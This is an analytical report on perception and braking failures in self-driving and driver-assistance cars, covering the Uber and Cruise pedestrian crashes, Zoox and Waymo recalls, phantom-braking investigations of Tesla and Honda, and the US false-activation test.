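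The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 110 m, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it relied on labels to predict where objects would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. It also used an object's earlier positions, but stopped using them whenever the label changed.

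| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
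| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

After most label changes, the software had only one position for Herzberg and predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough to collect a few positions, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, like a car or a cyclist. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, neither prediction put her in the car's path. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.5 m/s, she would have moved about 5.5 m sideways between the lidar's first detection and that moment, so her earlier positions, taken together, would have shown someone crossing the road. The simulated Apollo car that failed to brake for a pedestrian with a broken track had much the same problem.

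Labeling Herzberg a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned them no goal, and it could use their observed speed to predict their path only while their label stayed the same. Making labels slower to change (hysteresis) would have preserved more of Herzberg's tracking history, but it could also have prolonged the wrong assumption that she was following the lane.

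### A delay meant to prevent false alarms

When Uber's software placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane, it planned to steer around it. Three tenths of a second later, the object was fully in the lane and there was no longer room. The software treated this as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the employee could take over.

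Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had already rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not say how many of those cars had braked needlessly. But the delay began only when ordinary braking was no longer enough. It protected following drivers from false alarms that lasted less than a second, while also postponing braking by a second in every real emergency.

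When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and moving at 19 m/s, so it could no longer stop in time. If its brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed it at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 12 m/s instead of 17 m/s. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, longer than the car had left. Also, if full braking could no longer prevent a collision, Uber's design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

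Two other safeguards failed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the employee was looking away from the road for at least the last five seconds and had probably been streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

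After the crash, Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when this could only reduce the speed of impact. It raised the limit on how quickly braking force could increase to 20 m/s³, so the car would reach full braking in 0.35 seconds. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

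Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the actual impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.5 m/s², gently enough that a false alarm would have done little harm.

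The simulation can't show which change made the difference, because Uber tested them all at once, along with other changes. It also can't show how the changes affected false alarms. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but by then it had resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and was driving no faster than 25 mph. A car can stop from that speed in about 12 m, so it seldom has to brake hard on doubtful evidence.

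### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, then hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), injuring her severely.

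The most detailed technical account is by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted copy with California's utilities regulator. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's software had detected, labelled and tracked her correctly. Within a second of that first collision, it was labelling and tracking her only intermittently. The software eventually braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, regardless of what occupied it. Ignoring labels therefore helped, but only slightly, because the braking command came just a quarter of a second before the Cruise car hit her and reduced its speed by only 0.5 mph.

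The software then classified the collision by checking where tracked objects had been just before the impact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The track placed her beside the car, and the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a stopping place.

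Exponent concludes that the intermittent label did not contribute to the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person, which is a sensible precaution when the label is in doubt. It didn't help here because the software had the woman's position wrong. When software labels a plastic sheet a pedestrian, by contrast, it has the position right but the label wrong.

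The car had other evidence of a person underneath it. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs without labelling or tracking them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without this fault detection the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

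Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculates that the car had to request braking by then to avoid her. Because perception takes time, the car would have needed to react earlier, when the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did. Exponent doubts that even this would have been enough, but its published figures suggest otherwise. At 17.6 mph, the car could have stopped in about 7 m with hard braking, and it was then about 23 m from where it hit her. The blacked-out passages may contain an explanation.

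Koopman also criticizes what the car did before the Nissan hit her. While she was still crossing the Cruise car's lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Soon afterwards, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only for conflicts involving its own car.

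The dragging is less disputed. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make the car pull over by itself. If so, the design resembles Uber's delay, since a measure against a common nuisance made a rare emergency worse. He recommends a short wait for remote assistance after a collision. In this case, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it had started moving again in less than two.

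Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 cars and gives the same cause, software that classified a frontal collision as a lateral one. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

In a similar case in May 2025, an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that a car that was stationary or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. A tracker that deletes an object as soon as the sensors lose it is poorly suited to this situation, because a person who disappears from view next to a stationary car is probably still there.

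### What Cruise told the regulators

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, in part because of what the company had failed to say about the crash. According to a report in the same Cruise filing by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but generally did not mention it, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Reporters saw a shorter video without the dragging.

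Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also the firm's client, and that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the technical report present Cruise as favourably as possible. That is a good reason to doubt Exponent's view that the first impact may have been unavoidable, but less reason to doubt the account of the misread impact, which reflects badly on Cruise's software.

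### Motorcycles that hit braking cars

In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars within five days. Both cars had braked harder than necessary, according to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA. In Las Vegas on April 24, the car braked for a cyclist beside it just as a motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco on April 28, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

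In Las Vegas, the car braked for a real cyclist, and nothing in the chronology suggests that the software mislabeled the cyclist. In San Francisco, the object was also real, but the software wrongly predicted a collision. A better detector might therefore have made no difference in either case. But the crashes do confirm that needless hard braking can make the person behind run into the car, a step in the plastic-sheet example that otherwise depends on calculation.

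NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists a motorcyclist rapidly approaching the rear of the vehicle among the situations that could trigger the braking. The San Francisco car may therefore have been reacting to the motorcycle. If so, braking was the wrong response, because it closes the gap to a vehicle approaching from behind.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking when other road users follow closely. One cause was that the sensors measured less precisely at such short distances. The car could also react to a wrongly perceived risk ahead, unrelated to the road user behind, which is more like braking for a sheet of plastic.

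NHTSA opened an investigation of the Zoox crashes in May 2024. Zoox told the agency that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk to safety, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor. It added that neither problem had recurred after April 28 and that neither had ever occurred in its driverless robotaxis. Zoox still recalled the software in March 2025, citing NHTSA's position and the value of transparency. The recall covered 258 vehicles, all of which already had new software.

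Zoox's reasoning resembles an expected-cost calculation. But the absence of further cases is weak evidence that the situations are unlikely, because Zoox introduced interim measures the day after each crash and later updated the software. The record after April 28 therefore doesn't show how often the original software would have made the same errors. The low severity may also have been partly luck, since a motorcyclist who hits the back of a car has little protection. The recall did not end complaints about Zoox's brakes. Test drivers said that its modified test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

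### Smoke that should have stopped the car

A car can mistake exhaust or steam for a solid obstacle and brake. Zoox's recall of July 2026 involved the opposite error, in which a car failed to stop short of a real hazard. On June 20, an empty robotaxi came to a fire hidden by heavy smoke, and emergency crews had not yet closed off the scene with cones. The car drove into the scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and the crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes (*Zoox's Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044 (2026)*).

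The recall covered 105 robotaxis, and Zoox installed new software on July 15. The company reviewed its records and reported no other event of this kind. It left the form's cause field blank. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes the danger as a car driving into an area of low visibility, which raises the risk of crashing or getting in the way of emergency crews. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that the agency had recently called on self-driving car companies to improve how their cars respond to emergencies.

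The incident exposes a risk in the filters that remove airborne matter from a point cloud. If the software deletes every smoke point because smoke isn't solid, the road ahead may look empty when the sensors can't see through the smoke. A safer world model would record the area behind the smoke as unknown, so the planner could slow down in advance. The car could still drive through a thin plume of exhaust if the sensors detected clear road behind it.

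### Wrong predictions about other vehicles

A car can also detect and label everything around it correctly but mispredict what will happen next. In Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car collided. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how such a collision could happen at speeds above 40 mph. Another vehicle edges out of a driveway and stops, but the robotaxi's software makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will continue into the lane. The robotaxi plans its path around that prediction and can't respond in time when the other vehicle stays put. Calibration tests measure the same overconfidence in detectors, but here it affects a forecast of movement. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* likewise followed a collision in which the software had mispredicted how an articulated vehicle would move.

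In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. From September 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses but drove on before the lights were off and the arm was retracted. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software wrongly predicted that the car might be in their way and moved it forward to clear the path.

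The feature was an existing rule that began to cause trouble only after a software release dated August 20, 2025, in which Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The combination of the rule and the new prediction method caused the behaviour.

Waymo installed a correction between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to its cars illegally passing school buses, and no collisions. The company believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that happened in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that by mid-January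 the district had counted 24 violations in all, the latest only days earlier.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that there were no violations, because the first event that Waymo linked to the defect, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation.

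The original explanation may still be right despite the later incidents, because Waymo may have corrected one cause while others remained. NHTSA wants to find out what caused the incidents after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the cars were still trying to get out of the buses' way or were driving past them for another reason.

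### From single cases to rates

A well-documented case can show how an error leads to harm, and engineers can rerun the recorded data to test their explanation. Uber did this with the Tempe crash. After the driveway collision, Zoox used simulation to find within two days that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so it let its cars return to slower roads.

Estimating how often a failure occurs from a case is much harder. On recall forms, companies typically report that 100% of the vehicles have the defect. This means only that every listed car ran the faulty software, which might fail once in a million miles or once in a hundred million.

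Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. The company reviewed its driving data and ran simulations to get this estimate, because one crash gives very little information about the rate. If the fleet had driven 5 million miles with one such crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

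Sources give different counts of past pedestrian injuries. Quinn Emanuel's report, citing Cruise, calls the October crash the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation after Cruise had stopped operating, counts five collisions with pedestrians, three with injuries. The two counts may cover different cars or periods. NHTSA found the five collisions among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, so studying only the collisions would miss more than 99% of the reports.

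Crash records also undercount false alarms relative to missed obstacles. A car that fails to respond to a person in its path will probably hit them, and someone will investigate. A car that stops for a plastic sheet causes a crash only if another vehicle is close behind. If a vehicle is that close 5% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, 19 out of 20 such stops will leave no crash to investigate.

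## What fleet records show about unneeded braking

Some unneeded braking leaves a public record even when nothing hits the car, because owners complain to regulators and employers report injured test drivers. These records cover far more driving than crash investigations do, but they contain much less detail about each event.

### Tesla's phantom braking

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating sudden braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported that their cars braked at highway speeds without warning, often several times in one trip. The agency closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to act. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, and the agency had received 1,182 complaints.

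NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical case in which the car slows by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. The investigators identified no collisions.

Such a slowdown leaves most following drivers enough room, unlike the full stop in the plastic-sheet example. If the car slows by 20 mph and the driver behind does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 13 m. At 65 mph, only a driver following less than half a second behind would hit the car.

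The Teslas did not come to a complete stop, partly because drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. The investigation also covered only braking by Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. It excluded automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Although the absence of crashes is good evidence about brief slowdowns with an attentive driver, it is therefore weak evidence about hard stops in a car without one.

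Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected braking, and they may well have helped. But NHTSA also noticed that complaints followed publicity, such as a recall, news stories and the opening of the investigation. By its later count, complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. The cars probably didn't become three times worse in seven weeks, so the later decline in reports may partly reflect fading attention.

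The timing of some of the complaints and of Tesla's own field data matched the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This fits the argument that a second sensor can reveal a camera's mistake, since a shadow that looks like an obstacle to a camera returns no radar echo. But Tesla must have changed its software when it removed the radar, so the timing can't show which change was responsible.

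The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that doing so did not rule out a safety defect.

### When emergency braking misfires

NHTSA's investigations of Honda did concern automatic emergency braking, and they recorded crashes and injuries. The first began in the same month as the Tesla case. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six crashes among an estimated 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024 the agency widened the investigation to about three million vehicles and moved to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024).

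NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 1,294 complaints to the agency, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding reports from other sources, including Honda, and removing duplicates brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives the figures for a second investigation, which covers the Honda Insight and Passport, as of the start of its engineering analysis.

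| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Alleged crashes | Injury incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 |

Carrier Management calls the 2,876 reports consumer complaints, but the figure is probably the total from all sources. About 1.6% of them involved an alleged crash. At the same rate, the Tesla reports would have included more than 400 alleged crashes instead of none. The most likely reason for the difference is that emergency braking is harder and more abrupt. People are also more likely to report a crash than a scare, but that applies to Tesla owners too.

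In the CR-V and Accord case, at least 46 of the 93 injury incidents must have happened without a crash, even if every crash hurt someone. Hard braking can therefore injure people in the car without a collision.

These are allegations, and Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners told the agency that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. Both accounts could be true. If a false alarm depends on the angle of the sun or a reflection at one bend in the road, a dealer is unlikely to see it on a test drive.

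Complaints to the regulator are also a small share of all reports, and that share varies between manufacturers. Tesla held 25,731 reports of its own, about 22 for every complaint that reached the agency. Honda held 412 for the Insight and Passport, about four for every complaint. Public complaints therefore can't be used to rank makes, and no standard factor converts them into an estimate of the true number of events.

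### Injuries to test drivers

Employers in the United States must record certain workplace injuries, and these records cover test drivers but not ordinary passengers. TechCrunch reviewed such filings from Waymo, Zoox and their contractors in August 2026. According to SlashGear's account of that investigation, sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

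In one case that SlashGear describes, the car braked for real children, and the test driver was injured seriously enough to miss 175 days of work. Ignoring the children would have been far more dangerous. Better recognition wouldn't have removed the need to brake, though earlier detection might have allowed a gentler stop.

Other stops had no known cause. Transdev, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for a reason not given in the filing. In at least two more cases the car braked hard for no clear reason, and BGR raises the possibility that Waymo's software had wrongly perceived an obstacle. That may be what happened, but a test driver can also overlook a real cyclist, so the lack of a clear reason in an injury report doesn't establish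 that the road was empty.

The Zoox drivers' accounts of braking for nonexistent debris come closest to describing false detections. But some cars stopped because the self-driving system shut down over an internal problem, which the company calls a "nogo" event. Such a stop feels the same to the person in the seat, even though the car may have perceived the road accurately.

Waymo responded that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars had driven with human operators. Zoox said it took injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Necessity is a fair defense of braking for the children, but not of braking for debris that wasn't there. The mileage comparison would be more persuasive if the companies published the miles for the same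 cars and years, along with the number of hard stops that injured nobody.

The filings also cover only people at work. A robotaxi passenger who gets a sore neck from a needless stop may never report it.

### Cars hit from behind

Self-driving cars are often rear-ended. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents before the Tempe crash. Other vehicles rear-ended the test cars in 25 of these and hit them from the side in eight more.

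Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found a similar pattern in a later and much larger fleet. It reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 driverless-car crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that hurt someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
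| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopping for a passenger to get in or out | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that a speeding driver hit | 1 |

The figure of 48 out of 78 doesn't measure phantom braking, because half of these cars were waiting at a sign or a light. Speeding drivers also hit cars that have done nothing unusual. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* describes a crash on a Los Angeles freeway in May 2024. According to Waymo, the other car was going about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone.

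A high share of rear-end crashes can result from good driving. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, and in 40 of them another vehicle hits the fleet's car from behind. If better software prevents 50 of the other 60 crashes and changes nothing else, the rear-end share rises from 40% to 80%, although the number of rear-end crashes is still 40.

Understanding AI identified two rear-end crashes that may have followed phantom braking. In one, the Waymo stopped after detecting "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the Waymo started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. In Phoenix, another vehicle hit a third car that had braked, perhaps abruptly, and changed lanes. That car was responding to a real hazard, a dog that had entered the road.

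Waymo probably drove at least 100 million miles in those seven months. Two crashes in 100 million miles would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 14 million miles to one in 400 million. Even from an exact crash rate, we couldn't calculate the number of false stops without knowing how often they lead to serious crashes. Two crashes would imply about 40 false stops if one in 20 led to a serious crash, but 4,000 if only one in 2,000 did.

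Rear-end counts can also leave out crashes caused by an unneeded stop. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane while trying to do the same, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, and its software had probably perceived the road correctly, but the case shows that a badly placed stop can cause a crash between other vehicles.

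### Is needless braking a serious hazard?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who advised NHTSA on safety, thinks phantom braking is a serious problem and that the industry has been too quick to blame the drivers behind. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she points out that phantom braking has affected self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance from many manufacturers. She considers it a failure that nobody had anticipated and whose cause was still unknown. She also writes that self-driving cars seem to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers for the amount they drive, but the article doesn't show how she got this figure.

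One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that was turning left across traffic in June 2022. Its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection, where the Prius hit it and people in both cars were hurt. This was a wrong prediction about a real car rather than a false detection, but it supports her broader point that stopping is not automatically the safe choice when the software is uncertain.

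Waymo's overall crash rate, however, is lower than that of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

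To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes, from all companies, met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64. Some of these judgements could be wrong, but probably not enough of them to turn a 68% reduction into an increase. Waymo's own research, cited in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries over more than 220 million miles.

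Cummings and the insurers' researchers could both be right. The study's figures work out to about 128 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo and 400 for human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of Waymo's crashes and 40 of the human drivers' involved being hit from behind. Waymo cars would then be hit from behind at twice the rate but still have 68% fewer crashes overall.

Waymo's overall crash rate rules out the possibility that needless braking causes enough crashes to cancel the benefits of its other driving. Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes a crash caused by phantom braking even if the police blamed the driver behind. But the rate doesn't measure injuries to passengers in hard stops without a collision. It also doesn't apply to other companies, and IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Zoox or Cruise because it had mileage only for Waymo.

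### Debris that can do damage

A company could reduce needless braking by having its cars ignore anything in the road that doesn't look like a vehicle, a person or an animal. Three crash reports that Waymo filed with the federal government in 2026 show the danger of doing this. All three cars were driving themselves with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo reported no injuries.

- In Mesa, Arizona, in January, an SUV hit a trash can in the road. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13565* (2026) describes how the can bounced off the SUV, rolled into the next lane and hit the front of a Waymo travelling at 65 mph, damaging the car.
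- In San Francisco the same month, a rolling suitcase fell out of the open back of an SUV. The Waymo behind began to slow but ran over the suitcase at 12 mph and dragged it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13665* (2026).
- In Sunnyvale, California, in May, a spare tyre came off a motorhome and bounced towards a Waymo. The car slowed but was still doing 26 mph when the tyre hit and damaged it, as NHTSA's *Report 30270-15290* (2026) records.

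In the simulated tests by Sun and colleagues, Apollo sometimes stopped for trash bins it had labelled as pedestrians. On the road in Mesa, a car with the same wrong label might have braked for a good reason. The narrative doesn't record whether the Waymo slowed or how its software classified the trash can. The suitcase and tyre cases show that detecting debris and slowing may not be enough when the debris appears at close range.

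These federal reports can't show how often debris is dangerous, because they exist only where something hit the car. If a Waymo correctly drives through a plastic sheet without damage, there is probably no report. There is also none if it brakes for the sheet by mistake when no one is behind the car.

### The US test for false activation

The U.S. safety standard for automatic emergency braking includes a test for unneeded braking. The standard applies to most new cars and other light vehicles built from September 1, 2029. A challenge to the rule was pending in a federal appeals court in early 2026, but VBOX Automotive (2026), a maker of test equipment, noted that the deadline had not moved. The text in force in August 2026 still gave the 2029 date.

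eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out the test in two parts. In the first, a car approaches a steel plate at 80 km/h. The plate lies flat on the road, like those that cover holes at roadworks, and is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick. In the second, the car drives at the same speed through a 4.5 m gap between two stationary dummy vehicles. In both, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

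That limit applies to peak braking strength, not duration. A car that lost 10 mph in two seconds would brake at about 2.2 m/s² and could pass, although Tesla owners complained about slowdowns in that range.

The plate and the gap are sensible choices, since flat metal can return a strong radar echo and a car can safely pass between two parked vehicles. But the test takes place in daylight on a dry track without debris, rain, fog or smoke. That excludes exhaust, spray, plastic sheeting and the glare of a low sun straight ahead.

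The same standard tests much more thoroughly whether a car brakes when it should. The car must avoid a stationary, slow or braking dummy vehicle, and adult and child mannequins that cross the road, stand still or walk along it, in some cases at night. To pass, it must brake for person-shaped objects that aren't people, including some whose legs don't move, so braking only for walking figures isn't enough. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to make their cars brake for anything shaped like a pedestrian, and the two false-activation tests do little to discourage braking for an upright sheet of plastic.

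### What the records leave out

Researchers can't estimate how often phantom braking happens without knowing how far the cars drove. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes, but don't have to report miles driven or whether a person was supervising. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which it put at 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The Tesla investigation would need the miles driven with cruise control or Autopilot switched on, before and after each software update. Without that figure, 45 reports in 2024 could mean that the cars improved, that people used the feature less, or that they stopped complaining.

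The federal crash data also leaves out near misses, such as when a car brakes for a false pedestrian and the driver behind stops a metre short. Near misses are probably much more common than crashes, so recording them could reveal a problem sooner. A useful record would include how much speed the car lost and how close the vehicle behind came.

The public reports don't include the contents of the car's world model, which is their most important omission for studying errors in it. In Waymo's report on the tyre, the word "tire" comes from someone at the company who wrote the report afterwards. The report doesn't give the software's label for the object, its confidence in that label or how long the object stayed in the world model. Tesla redacts even the description of what happened from its robotaxi crash reports, and China's government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI,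 although Baidu's robotaxi service there has announced more than 118 million driverless miles.

US regulators considered requiring data storage as an alternative to the braking standard's false-activation test, according to the contents list of the 2024 rule on GovInfo. The final standard includes the test but does not require data storage.

The data probably exists, at least for a while. Uber's car recorded enough for the NTSB to list the changes in how its software classified the pedestrian before the Tempe crash. With a similar log from the Waymo that stopped for a possible emergency vehicle, an investigator could check whether there was a siren or flashing lights, which sensor detected them, and how long the software treated them as present.
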